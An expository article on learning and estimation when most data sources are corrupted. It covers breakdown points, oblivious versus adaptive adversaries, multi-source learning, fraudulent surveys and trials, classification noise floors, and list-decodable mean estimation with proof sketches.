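# Learning and estimation when most data sources are corrupted

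## What is being estimated, and what can a corrupted majority do?

Robust statistics is the study of estimation when some of the data is wrong. The field goes back to the 1960s, and most of its results assume that only a small part of the data is wrong, such as a few misread instruments or careless answers. Newer research is about what a learner can still do when most of the data is wrong.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, gave this question its usual form. A learner receives n observations. A share α of them, the inlier fraction, comes independently from the distribution of interest. About the remaining (1 − α)n the learner may assume nothing: they may be noise, or accurate data about something else, or the work of an opponent who has read the learner's algorithm. Nor does the learner know which observations are which. Here α is below one half unless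 stated. (Papers on light corruption usually write ε for the corrupted share, so ε = 1 − α.)

The target is most often the mean of the honest distribution, which for data with d coordinates is a list of d averages. The covariance describes how far each coordinate varies from its average and which coordinates vary together. In prediction problems, the target is a predictor, a rule that takes an input and guesses the output. A loss is a number that measures how bad a guess is, and a good predictor has a low expected loss on honest data. Charikar and colleagues cover both mean estimation and prediction with one formulation. Each observation contributes its own loss function, and the learner looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the honest distribution. If the loss is the squared distance to the observation, those parameters are the mean.

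Estimation requires some assumption about the honest data, even when nothing is assumed about the corrupted data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, show why with a family of distributions on the number line. In each distribution, exactly one point has positive probability, ε, and that point is also the mean. With clean data, one can find the mean by drawing samples until a value appears twice. But a corrupter who can overwrite a share ε of the sample can overwrite every copy of that value, which removes all information about the mean. The positive results therefore assume that honest data behave well in some way, for instance that they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution or that their covariance stays below a known bound.

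### The mean, the median and the halfway mark

Suppose five thermometers in one room read 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 20. If the last thermometer breaks and reads 1,000,000, the mean jumps to about 200,016, but the median stays at 20. If the fourth also breaks in the same way, the median is still 20. If the two lowest had broken instead, the median would be 22, which is still a reading from a working thermometer. If three thermometers break this way, the median is 1,000,000.

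An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is 1/n for the mean of n observations, which is close to zero in a large sample, and one half for the median.

In one dimension, the median provides this protection with very little loss of accuracy. Diakonikolas and Kane note that when a minority fraction ε of Gaussian data with unit variance is corrupted, the median is within a constant multiple of ε of the true mean, and that no estimator can beat an error of order ε, however much data it gets. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately can leave an error of about ε in each, and these errors add up to a distance of ε√d, which is 100 times ε when d is 10,000. Much of the recent work on robust estimation went into removing that factor of √d with a reasonable amount of computation, and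 it succeeded for data in which a minority is corrupted.

When more than half of the sources are corrupted, an adversary has better options than reporting a million. Suppose the three bad thermometers read 34, 35 and 36. These readings agree closely, so the two honest ones look like outliers, and a rule that discards whatever lies far from the bulk of the data will discard the honest readings. This small example shows why no method can identify the single right answer without additional information.

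But the majority's power is limited, and Charikar and colleagues build on that limit. Bad data that resemble the honest data can bias an answer only a little, and bad data that bias it strongly look different enough for an algorithm to separate them from the honest data. The majority can easily hide which group is honest, but it is much harder to hide that an honest group exists, at least when the honest data have a clear structure.

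### What the corrupter knows

Three models of corruption recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in what the corrupter sees before acting.

In the Huber model, observations are corrupted at random. Each one is drawn from the honest distribution D with probability α, and otherwise from a noise distribution N that the corrupter chooses. The sample therefore comes from the mixture αD + (1 − α)N. The corrupter may know D and the learner's algorithm when choosing N, but the false values are independent of one another and of the honest ones.

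An oblivious adversary has somewhat more freedom. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines it as one that must choose which positions in the sample to fill, and with what values, before the honest values are drawn, but can coordinate the false values with each other. An adaptive adversary sees the complete honest sample before choosing which observations to overwrite and what values to put there.

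Suppose an adversary can overwrite two of the five thermometer readings and wants to raise the median. An adaptive adversary sees the readings first, so it can replace 18 and 19 with huge values and always get a median of 22. An oblivious adversary has to choose two thermometers without seeing the readings. The median is then the highest remaining honest reading, which is 22 three times in five and otherwise 21 or 20.

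*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that a larger sample can offset the adaptive adversary's advantage. Any method that withstands an oblivious adversary will also withstand its adaptive counterpart if it is run on a random part of a larger sample. The adaptive adversary can tailor the false data to the full sample but cannot know which observations the random draw will keep. The proof covers adding, deleting and altering data, and it allows any corrupted share from 0 to 1, so it applies to corrupted majorities too. A method that needs n observations against the oblivious adversary may need on the order of n⁴ against the adaptive one, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of values into which the adversary may turn an observation.

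An adaptive adversary unavoidably makes some problems require more observations than an oblivious one does. Canonne and colleagues studied Gaussian mean testing, where the learner only has to decide whether the mean is zero or at least a given distance from zero. For suitable parameters, n observations are enough against an oblivious adversary, but roughly n^(4/3) are needed against an adaptive one. They report no such gap for estimating the mean. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reports little gap when the learner has to choose between two fully specified distributions, because the two sample sizes are close once the corruption level is slightly rescaled. The clearest gap occurs on infinite domains, where Blanc and Valiant cite a later construction of a learning task that finitely many observations solve against an oblivious adversary who adds data, but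 that no finite number solves against an adaptive one.

So keeping a dataset secret from its corrupters usually helps little, and it does not solve the problem when honest data are in the minority. Blanc and Valiant's "oblivious" adversary can still choose each false value based on the value it replaces. In a stricter sense of "oblivious", the errors do not depend on the measurements they corrupt. It is then sometimes possible to identify a single right answer even when most of the data are corrupted.

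### Single observations and whole sources

How the bad data are spread across sources also matters. A source is a person, device, organisation or batch that contributes data and is honest or corrupted as a whole. Suppose ten hospitals each contribute 1,000 records, and 3,000 of the 10,000 records are false. If the false records are scattered evenly, every hospital's file is 30% false and none deserves more trust than another. If they fill the files of three hospitals, the other seven files are clean and will resemble each other as closely as samples of 1,000 should.

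*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) works out how much this helps in prediction problems. It cites an older result for scattered corruption. If an adversary can alter a share ε of the points in a single dataset, no algorithm can get its expected loss below 2ε with probability above one half, however much data it has. This holds even in an easy case, with two possible labels and a perfect predictor among the candidates. If the adversary instead controls less than half of the sources, the learner can come arbitrarily close to the best available predictor, provided that each source's dataset keeps growing. Adding more sources of a fixed size need not have that effect. Merging the datasets and running a robust method on the result also fails, because merging discards the record of which source supplied each point.

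The distinction between adaptive and oblivious corrupters also applies at this level. Konstantinov and colleagues separate a fixed-set adversary, such as a hacker who already controls certain machines, from a flexible-set adversary, who inspects all the datasets before choosing which sources to take over. Their guarantee covers both. In *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) consider users who each send a batch of samples, and point out that the two kinds of corruption coincide if each user sends only one sample.

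Grouping does not remove the barrier at one half. If six of the ten hospitals are corrupted, their files can agree just as well as the four honest ones do. Qiao and Valiant, who introduced the batch setting in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017), note that in their problem, real and invented distributions cannot be told apart once half of the batches are bad.

Real sources are often only partly corrupt. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) assign each observation its own known probability of being corrupted. For bounded observations, averaging those whose probability falls below some threshold and ignoring the rest is optimal up to constant factors. They suggest using past performance to obtain these probabilities. If every probability is one half or more, estimation is in general impossible.

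### Where honest data may be the minority

Theoretical papers usually motivate the problem with paid raters on crowdsourcing platforms, unreliable sensors, and federated training, in which many devices help train one model while their data stay on the device. Most of the sources could conceivably be corrupted in any of these settings, but the papers mostly assume this without measuring it. Qiao and Valiant's example is a phone keyboard that learns typing corrections from millions of users, some of whom want to embarrass the company. Their main theorem assumes that fewer than one source in 900 is malicious.

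In *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods*, Willard-Grace, Klima and colleagues (2026) surveyed Californian caregivers of children with chronic conditions online and offered each a $30 gift card. They judged 646 records valid and 905 fraudulent, an inlier fraction of about 0.42. In the valid records, 27% of the children had been in hospital in the past year, compared with 43% in all records combined. Latino families made up 55% of the valid respondents and 28% of all records combined. Simple filters would not have been enough, since a search for duplicate internet addresses caught 9% of the fraudulent records and the best combination of tools caught about 75%. The team classified the records by looking for patterns across many of them at once, so the 0.42 depends on their judgement.

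Other surveys have been worse. In 8 of 13 studies that Willard-Grace and colleagues reviewed, more than half of the responses were fraudulent. *Attack of the bots* describes a health survey that collected 13 apparently genuine responses over six months. Someone then posted the link on social media, and the total reached 4,709. Estimates of the fraudulent share vary widely. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* cites one dataset in which researchers classed 94.5% of 271 responses as fraudulent and another in which about 27% of 709 possibly came from bots.

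Pooled medical data are a more ambiguous case. Zou, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, gathered the randomised trials of a hormone treatment that some fertility clinics offer as an extra. Eight trials shared their patient-level data, and seven of these passed a trustworthiness check. Of the trials that did not share data, 14 had a full text to examine, and all 14 failed. The seven trusted trials showed no benefit (odds ratio for clinical pregnancy 1.04), whereas the trials without shared data showed a large one (1.87). Earlier reviews had pooled all the trials and concluded that the treatment worked, much as a mean is distorted by corrupted values. However, trials often failed the check because they were registered late or not at all, which is far from proof that their data were invented.

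Medicine as a whole looks less corrupted than this. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites one analysis that found false data in 14% of more than 500 trials submitted to one journal, and a guideline that excluded 45% of eligible trials as untrustworthy. In some areas, though, honest sources are a minority. In 2009, *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* found that only about 7% of the self-described randomised trials in its sample had actually randomised their patients.

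In the last kind of case, the corrupted sources have done nothing wrong. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) describes a market survey in which each customer rated a few products and nobody recorded who the customers were. If a researcher later wants to know what full-time students prefer, and students are a small share of the sample, then everyone else counts as corrupted, even if they answered sincerely. If the question were about pensioners, the students would count as corrupted instead. Similarly, if a researcher uses medical records to study people with a rare mutation that the records do not mention, the patients without the mutation count as corrupted. Whether a source is honest in this technical sense depends on the question, and the data may not reveal which question the researcher has in mind.

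A method can handle such data in three ways. It can return one estimate, as the median does, which requires an honest majority or a restriction on the adversary. It can return a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth (list-decodable learning). For the market survey, the list would contain several complete sets of preferences, one of them roughly the students'. Or it can use a reference set, a small dataset known to come from the distribution of interest, to help choose the answer (semi-verified learning). Here, that means hiring a few students to rate some of the products.

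## Why can no method name the single right answer unaided?

Suppose half of a dataset is genuine and clusters around 0, while the other half is fake and forms a cluster of the same shape around 10. If the cluster at 10 were genuine and the one at 0 were fake, the pooled data would be identical. An estimate depends only on the data, so it would be the same in both cases. The right answer is 0 in one case and 10 in the other, so any estimate is off by at least 5 in one of them.

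Charikar and colleagues use this symmetry to explain why accurate estimation looks impossible once α falls to one half. More computing power would not help, and neither would more data, because a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of two identical clusters. The corrupter also chooses the distance between the clusters, and can raise the unavoidable error to 5,000 by moving the false one to 10,000.

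A smaller honest share makes the corrupter's job easier. If α is 0.4, the corrupter can use 40% of the data for the copy and put the remaining 20% anywhere, as long as that place is the same in both worlds. If α is 0.6, the copy can hold at most 40% of the data, so the learner can recognise the honest cluster by its size if the clusters are well separated.

With α = 1/3, the data can form three equal clusters, say centred at 0, 10 and 20, and any of the three could be the genuine data. Because the centres are 10 apart, any single estimate is off by at least 5 in at least two of these three cases. An estimate of 10, which is both the mean and the median of the pooled data, is right in one case and off by 10 in the other two. An estimate of 5 is off by 5, 5 and 15.

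Choosing at random does not help. A random answer has the same distribution in all three worlds, and it can never be within 5 of two centres. The learner's chances of landing within 5 of the true centre in the three worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one world the chance is at most 1/3. With 1/α equal clusters, the best chance any method can guarantee is α.

### The breakdown point

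Robust statistics had its own version of this barrier by the early 1980s, in the form of a limit on the breakdown point. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, give the usual formula for a finite sample. Let T be an estimator and x a sample of n observations. The breakdown point of T at x is

(1/n) · min{k : sup |T(x) − T(y)| = ∞},

where y runs over all samples that differ from x in at most k observations, and a supremum (sup) of ∞ means that the estimate can be moved without limit.

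The limit of one half applies to estimators that are translation equivariant, meaning that adding c to every observation raises the estimate by c. This is a reasonable requirement for an average temperature, since converting readings from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to each one and should add the same amount to the estimate.

Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a short proof for samples of even size. Oja splits the sample into two halves, A and B, and makes two corrupted versions of it. The first adds c to every observation in A and leaves B alone. The second leaves A alone and subtracts c from every observation in B. The first version is the second with c added to every observation, so if the estimator shifts with the data, the two estimates differ by exactly c. Yet each version differs from the original sample in only half of its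 observations. If altering half of the sample could move the estimate by at most M, the two estimates would be at most 2M apart, which is false when c is larger than 2M. Altering half of the data is therefore enough to break any estimator of this kind.

For a sample of size n, the highest possible breakdown point is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, credits this bound to Donoho's 1982 work and notes that it is sharp. With five thermometers, the bound is three out of five, which the median achieves. *Projection depth for functional data* (2025) uses the same argument to show that a median for entire curves cannot have a breakdown point above one half.

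For some quantities, the limit on the breakdown point is below one half. Davies and Gather show that the limit is (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of the data that a suitable transformation can leave in place while moving the rest. For an average, the transformation is a shift, which moves every observation, so Δ is zero. A measure of spread has to respond when the data are stretched around a point, and stretching doesn't move observations already at that point. If 20% of the readings are identical, a measure of spread that scales with the data can have a breakdown point of at most 40%.

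A breakdown point of 1 is easy to get if estimates are not required to move with the data. An estimator that always returns 20 degrees has a breakdown point of 1, since no corrupter can move it. Davies and Gather point out that a statistician who knows the range in which the answer lies can also get a breakdown point of 1, by cutting off estimates at the ends of that range. But the symmetry argument also applies to these estimators. If the clusters at 0, 10 and 20 all lie inside the permitted range, the cut-off limits how large the error can get but doesn't show which cluster is honest. A breakdown point of 1 is therefore not evidence that an estimator can cope with a corrupted majority.

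Davies and Gather themselves say that the link between translation equivariance, where the estimate moves with the data, and the breakdown limit of one half is fragile. They take the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and add a copy of it shifted by a large amount λ. Every translation-equivariant estimator breaks down on these six numbers as λ grows. But if the first number of the copy is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, it is easy to design a translation-equivariant estimator that stays near the original three. Rousseeuw was less convinced by this, since breakdown is a worst-case concept and one bad case is enough. A second objection is that such an estimator can favor the original three numbers only because of the extra 0.01, and if the shifted three are the genuine data, the same rule picks the corrupted ones.

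A more practical complaint about the breakdown point is that it only registers infinite damage. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines a measure for smaller damage, the share of the data a corrupter must alter to move an estimate by a chosen amount. With the five thermometers that read 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, altering one reading can move the median by 1 degree, altering two can move it by 2, and altering three can move it without limit, so the threshold breakdown point is 1/5 for a shift of 1 degree, 2/5 for 2 degrees and 3/5 for anything larger. For the mean it is 1/5 whatever the shift. As the chosen amount goes to infinity, the threshold breakdown point becomes the classical one. The paper also applies the idea to significance tests, measuring the share of observations that would have to change to reverse the result.

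Other recent work generalises the classical definition. Roy and colleagues (2026) proposed a version for very large samples. *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2026) describes this version as including the earlier definitions as special cases. None of these refinements removes the symmetry at one half.

### Error rates just below one half

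While the corrupted share ε stays below one half, a single answer is possible, but it gets worse as ε rises. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, worked out how much worse for Gaussian data with variance σ² in each of d coordinates. Earlier results of this generality had kept ε a fixed distance away from one half. Their adversary is adaptive and can alter a share ε of the N observations. Up to constant factors, the best achievable squared error is the larger of

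σ²d / (N(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)),

where e ≈ 2.718.

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which would be σ²d/N with clean data. Corruption shrinks the effective sample size from N to N(1 − 2ε), roughly as if each false observation cancelled a clean one. If 4,900 of 10,000 observations are false, the effective sample size is 200. To prove this, Peng and Neykov construct an adversary that keeps the squared error to at least half of what the best estimator would achieve with 200 clean observations.

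The second term remains however large the sample is. It comes from pairs of Gaussians that overlap enough for an adversary to make them indistinguishable. The adversary can do this when their total variation distance is at most about 2ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Gaussian tails are thin, so the distance between two Gaussians gets close to 1 before their means are very far apart, which is why the second term grows only logarithmically. Both terms are infinite when ε is one half, but the first grows much faster as ε approaches that value. When ε goes from 0.49 to 0.4999, the second term doubles and the first grows a hundredfold. Near one half, a shortage of usable data is therefore often the more urgent problem.

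Peng and Neykov match these lower bounds with a tournament between candidate means. Given two candidates, the method prefers the one closer to a majority of the observations. This makes sense only when uncorrupted observations outnumber corrupted ones.

### The floor for classification

Prediction has a similar barrier, which limits accuracy well before half of the data are corrupted. In the malicious noise model, each training example is correct with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the corrupter supplies any input with any label. (Papers on classification write η for the corrupted share, so η = 1 − α.) Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no learner that gives each input a fixed label can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η) on future data.

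The floor exists because two different rules can produce the same training data. Suppose two rules agree on every input except x\*, which makes up a share p of honest inputs. One rule labels x\* positive and the other labels it negative. Correctly labelled copies of x\* then make up a share (1 − η)p of the training data, and the corrupter uses its whole share η to submit x\* with the opposite label. If η = (1 − η)p, both labels appear equally often under either rule, so the learner cannot tell from the data which rule is true. Whichever label it picks for x\*, it is wrong under one of the rules on a share p = η/(1 − η) of future inputs.

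According to Lampert's *Robust Learning from Multiple Sources*, if a tenth of the data is malicious, the guaranteed error cannot go below 11%. If two fifths is malicious, it cannot go below 66%, which is worse than guessing. When the malicious fraction η reaches 1/2, the bound is 100%, so no useful guarantee is possible. The same bound limits how much corruption a learner can tolerate. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that no learner can guarantee an error of ε once η is at least ε/(1 + ε), however large the sample. Guaranteeing an error of 5% therefore requires that fewer than about 4.8% of the examples be malicious.

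The floor can be worse than guessing because Kearns and Li's result covers only learners that always predict the same label for a given input. A learner that tosses a coin whenever x\* comes up has an expected error of p/2 in both worlds. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that, in general, the optimal error with random predictions is half the old floor, or ½ · η/(1 − η). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner can beat this figure, but they could reach it only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a reasonable sample, they reached 6/7 of the old floor. Blanc's method needs a sample proportional to the VC dimension (a measure of how rich the set of candidate rules is) divided by the square of the permitted excess error.

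The learner cannot tell which examples are honest. Any subset of the right size that some candidate rule fits perfectly could be the honest one, so Blanc's method looks for a randomized predictor that does well on all such subsets. At η = 1/2 the optimal error is 50%, so in the worst case the learner can do no better than guess at random.

Blanc also treats the adaptive adversary. Against this adversary, the floor of 2η, where η is the corrupted share, again applies only if the learner predicts fixed labels. Random predictions lower the floor to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows the distribution of honest inputs.

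Blanc's figure does not depend on contrived data in which a single input appears repeatedly. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) shows that it also holds when the data form well-behaved clusters and a clear gap separates the two classes. In Li's construction, the two worlds differ only in the labels of one small cluster. The result limits the error achievable at a given η but leaves open how large η can get before learning fails altogether in this setting.

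In the malicious noise model of classification, the ratio η/(1 − η) is also the largest total variation distance between two honest distributions that a corrupter can make indistinguishable. At η = 1/2 this distance reaches its maximum of 1, so the corrupter can make any two distributions look alike, including the clusters at 0 and 10.

### Assumptions behind the barrier

The symmetry argument holds only if the adversary can give the false data any form and coordinate them. If the genuine observations are a third of the total and lie near 10, while the rest are scattered evenly between −1,000 and 1,000, the genuine cluster is easy to see even though it is a minority. Davies and Gather mention that it may be possible to find a small set of points lying very close to a straight line even when 99% of the data are noise. Restricting the adversary can therefore make a single answer possible again.

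The argument also assumes that the learner knows nothing beyond the dataset. One trusted reading of 10.2 would identify 10 as the answer in the three-cluster example, if the clusters are narrow. Vaguer knowledge may only narrow the choice. For example, knowing that the answer is below 15 rules out 20 but leaves 0 and 10 tied.

Finally, the argument assumes that the learner must give exactly one answer. A learner who may give three can return 0, 10 and 20. In every world one of these is right, though the learner cannot tell which from the data. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, the argument no longer applies.

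## How short and how accurate can a list of candidates be?

A learner that can't tell the honest cluster from false ones can still succeed if it may give several answers. Charikar and colleagues call a problem (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an algorithm can return at most m answers and guarantee that at least one lies within ε of the truth, where ε is the permitted error, not the corrupted share. The name comes from coding theory, where a receiver who can't restore a badly garbled message with certainty may still be able to narrow it down to a few possibilities.

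Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced the idea in 2008 for clustering, or sorting data into groups of similar items. According to Charikar and colleagues, that work tolerated only a small share of corrupted data, of order 1/k for k clusters. Its lists also typically grew exponentially with the number of coordinates d, which made them useless when d was large. In 2017, Charikar and colleagues published the first results on list-decodable estimation in high dimensions. They assumed only that the honest data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Their list had about 1/α candidates, one of them within about σ/√α of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors.

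If the list could be any length, the task would be easy. Suppose the honest data follow a Gaussian with identity covariance, so the coordinates are independent and each has variance 1. A learner could repeatedly pick k observations at random and add their average to the list. All k are honest with probability about α^k, so after about (1/α)^k attempts, one of the averages probably comes from honest data alone. That average is typically about √(d/k) from the true mean, where d is the number of coordinates. With 100 coordinates, an error of about 1 requires k = 100, and if α is 0.1, this method needs a list of about 10^100 entries.

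### Counting the candidates that one dataset can support

If a dataset consists of 1/α equal clusters, any accurate list needs at least 1/α entries. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, showed that a list of order 1/α is also long enough. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, give a simple version of the proof for Gaussian data. This version assumes unlimited data, so the learner knows the exact distribution D of the honest and false observations combined.

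Call a candidate mean μ consistent if an α share of the data could have come from a Gaussian centred at μ. In symbols, the condition is

D(x) ≥ α · N(μ, I)(x) at every point x,

where N(μ, I) is the density of the Gaussian with mean μ and identity covariance. The true mean always meets this condition, since the honest data supply exactly such a share. A false mean can meet it too, if the corrupter has supplied enough data to support it.

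The learner builds its list one entry at a time. It adds any consistent candidate at least a distance r from every entry already on the list, and stops when none are left. The true mean must then be within r of some entry, because otherwise the learner could still add it. The list can therefore be no longer than the largest set of consistent candidates that are all at least r apart.

To bound that number, let r = 10√log(1/α), with natural logarithms, which is about 15 for α = 0.1. If there are l such candidates, assigning every point in space to the nearest one divides the space into l regions that don't overlap. An observation from the Gaussian around one candidate can land in another's region only if it falls more than half of the way toward that other candidate, which is more than 7 standard deviations. The chance of this is less than one in a trillion, so even with 20 other candidates,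 well over half of each Gaussian's probability lies in its own region.

At least an α fraction of the data matches each candidate's Gaussian, and at least half of that fraction lies in the candidate's own region. Each region therefore holds at least α/2 of the data. Together the regions can't hold more than all of the data, so l · α/2 ≤ 1, and l is at most 2/α. For α = 0.1, the list has at most 20 entries. Chen and colleagues state a looser bound of 4/α. One half is a very cautious figure at this distance, because almost all of each Gaussian's probability lies in its own region. With α = 0.1, 11 regions would hold about 110% of the data, so the list can have at most 10 entries.

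The proof works because the same data can't support two candidates this far apart. A corrupter therefore needs a separate α fraction of the data for each false candidate. The argument doesn't depend on the number of coordinates.

The list has an entry near every consistent candidate, so the learner doesn't need to know in advance which group is of interest. If the data are a mixture of Gaussian groups that each make up at least an α share, every group's mean is a consistent candidate and has an entry nearby. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to learn mixtures. Once the groups are much further apart than the list's error, assigning each observation to its nearest entry sorts almost all of the data into the right groups.

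### The smallest error that a short list allows

Short lists limit accuracy. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that for Gaussian data, the best error is of order √log(1/α) if the length of the list is at most a fixed power of 1/α. If the learner knows only that the honest data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the best error is of order 1/√α. Up to constant factors, these formulas give about 2.1 and 10 standard deviations at α = 0.01, and about 3 and 100 at α = 0.0001. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that in this setting, the error often must grow without limit as α falls to zero.

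Bounds on higher moments give cases in between. The k-th moment is the average of the k-th power of the distance from the mean, and bounding a higher moment restricts extreme values more tightly. With a bound on the k-th moment, for even k, the best error is of order α^(−1/k), which is about 3.2 for k = 4 and α = 0.01.

All of these rates reflect how far the mean of an α share of the honest data can be from the mean of all the honest data. In a one-dimensional Gaussian, the highest 1% of values average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Another distribution with the same variance can have 1% of its values almost 10 standard deviations above the mean, if the other 99% are equal.

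Under bounded covariance, a longer list doesn't help unless its length grows with the number of coordinates. For example, suppose each coordinate of the data is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, independently of the rest. The observations with a 10 in the first coordinate make up 1% of the data, and they could well be the uncorrupted ones, since their first coordinate doesn't vary and each of the others has a variance of about 1. The group with a 10 in any other coordinate is just as plausible. The means of any two of these groups are about 14 apart, so a list that guarantees an error below 7 needs a separate entry for each coordinate.

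This example works only if the honest data can have an odd shape. If the honest data are known to be Gaussian, the learner can reject a group that merely consists of extreme values in one coordinate. That leaves room to improve on an error of order √log(1/α), which is large enough to matter. Two identity-covariance Gaussians whose means are 2.1 apart have a total variation distance of about 0.7, so even the best entry on a short list can describe a distribution that overlaps little with the honest one.

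### Buying accuracy with a longer list

Surrounding each entry of the short list with a fine grid of further candidates reduces the error, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension d. Before Chen and colleagues' work in November 2025, it was unknown whether any list could be highly accurate without getting longer as d increases.

Chen and colleagues proved that it can, for Gaussian data with identity covariance. Any error ε smaller than that of the short list is achievable with a list of length

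exp(C · log²(1/α)/ε²),

where C is a constant and d doesn't appear. They also proved that some datasets require a list of this form, with a smaller constant in place of C. When ε is about √log(1/α), the exponent is a multiple of log(1/α), and the length is a power of 1/α, in line with the earlier result. For smaller ε the list can become enormous, but the trusted data needed to choose from it grow only with the logarithm of its length.

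Earlier proofs couldn't reach this accuracy because they relied on overlap. Roughly, they showed that some group of observations shares at least an α portion of its members with the honest group and that both groups are well behaved, so their means can't be far apart. But the shared members might be the most extreme 1% of the honest data, whose mean is 2.7 standard deviations from the honest mean. Overlap alone can't rule this out, so these proofs can't push the error below the distance between those two means. The consistency condition is stricter because it requires enough data at every point where a candidate's Gaussian would put some.

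The new proof again assigns each point to its nearest candidate, which divides the space into regions called Voronoi cells. For a list of l candidates, let qᵢ be the probability that a sample from the i-th candidate's Gaussian lands in that candidate's cell. By the same budget argument as before, q₁ + … + q_l is at most 1/α. Every qᵢ was close to 1 when the candidates were 15 apart, but when they are only ε apart, the cells can be so narrow that every qᵢ is tiny. The proof has to show that these tiny probabilities still add up to more than 1/α if the list is too long.

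It does so by comparing each cell with a simpler region. Let the origin be the middle of a cluster of candidates, and let x be a random point drawn from a Gaussian centred there. Let p_i be the probability that candidate i lies furthest in the direction of x. Some candidate always lies furthest, so the p_i add up to 1. The points x for which candidate i lies furthest form a cone with its tip at the origin.

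The flat walls of this cone are parallel to the walls of the candidate's Voronoi cell. If the cell is shifted to put its candidate at the origin, the cone's walls pass through the origin, while each wall of the cell lies halfway to a neighbouring candidate, at least ε/2 from the origin. The shifted cell therefore contains the whole cone and everything within ε/2 of it. So q_i is at least p_i, and the q's add up to at least 1. Showing that their sum is more than 1/α requires measuring how much probability the extra margin adds.

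Gaussian isoperimetry gives a lower bound on that amount. Among all regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat wall) gains the least probability from an added margin. A half-space with a probability of one in a million starts about 4.75 standard deviations from the centre. A margin of 0.5 moves its wall in to 4.25 and multiplies the probability by about 10.5. The same margin multiplies the probability of a 1% half-space by only 3.4. In general, a margin of ε/2 multiplies a small probability p by at least about exp(cε√log(1/p)), for some constant c, when ε is at most 1. This factor grows as p shrinks, so it is large for the small cells of a long list.

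Suppose for simplicity that all l candidates win equally often, so that each p_i is 1/l. With a million candidates spaced at least 1 apart, the q's then add up to at least 10.5. If α is 0.1, the data can support a total of only 10, so a million candidates are too many. More generally, the budget requires

exp(cε√log l) ≤ 1/α, and therefore log l ≤ log²(1/α)/(c²ε²).

This also explains why halving ε quadruples the exponent. With half the margin, √log l can be twice as large before the data run out, so log l can be four times as large. At a spacing of 0.5, it takes about 10^20 equally likely candidates to exceed the budget for α = 0.1. (An exact quadrupling would give 10^24, but the rule becomes accurate only as ε gets smaller.)

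The candidates may not win equally often. If their probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a few large cells would hold almost all of the probability. Large cells gain little from a margin, so the total would stay bounded however long the list became. Chen and colleagues rule this out with Sudakov's inequality, a result about the maximum of many Gaussian quantities. If l candidates are at least ε apart, the inequality implies that the winner's average score (its inner product with x) is at least of order ε√log l. But if a few candidates nearly always won, this average would stay below a fixed multiple of the distance from the origin to the furthest candidate. The two bounds conflict for a long enough list, so the wins must be spread over many candidates.

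Going straight from the short list to error ε in this way would give an exponent of order log⁴(1/α)/ε⁶. Chen and colleagues get the better exponent by working in stages. They cover the candidates with balls of radius 10√log(1/α), then halve the radius repeatedly until it is below ε/2. At radius r, covering each ball from the previous stage takes at most exp(C log²(1/α)/r²) new balls. These exponents quadruple from one stage to the next, so the final stage accounts for most of their sum.

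With a finite dataset, a learner can't check the density at every point. Chen and colleagues outline a weaker test that compares the data with the candidate's Gaussian only on regions bounded by at most l flat walls, and allows a small discrepancy. Every Voronoi cell is such a region. The true mean passes with high probability if the dataset is large enough, and the rest of the proof needs little change.

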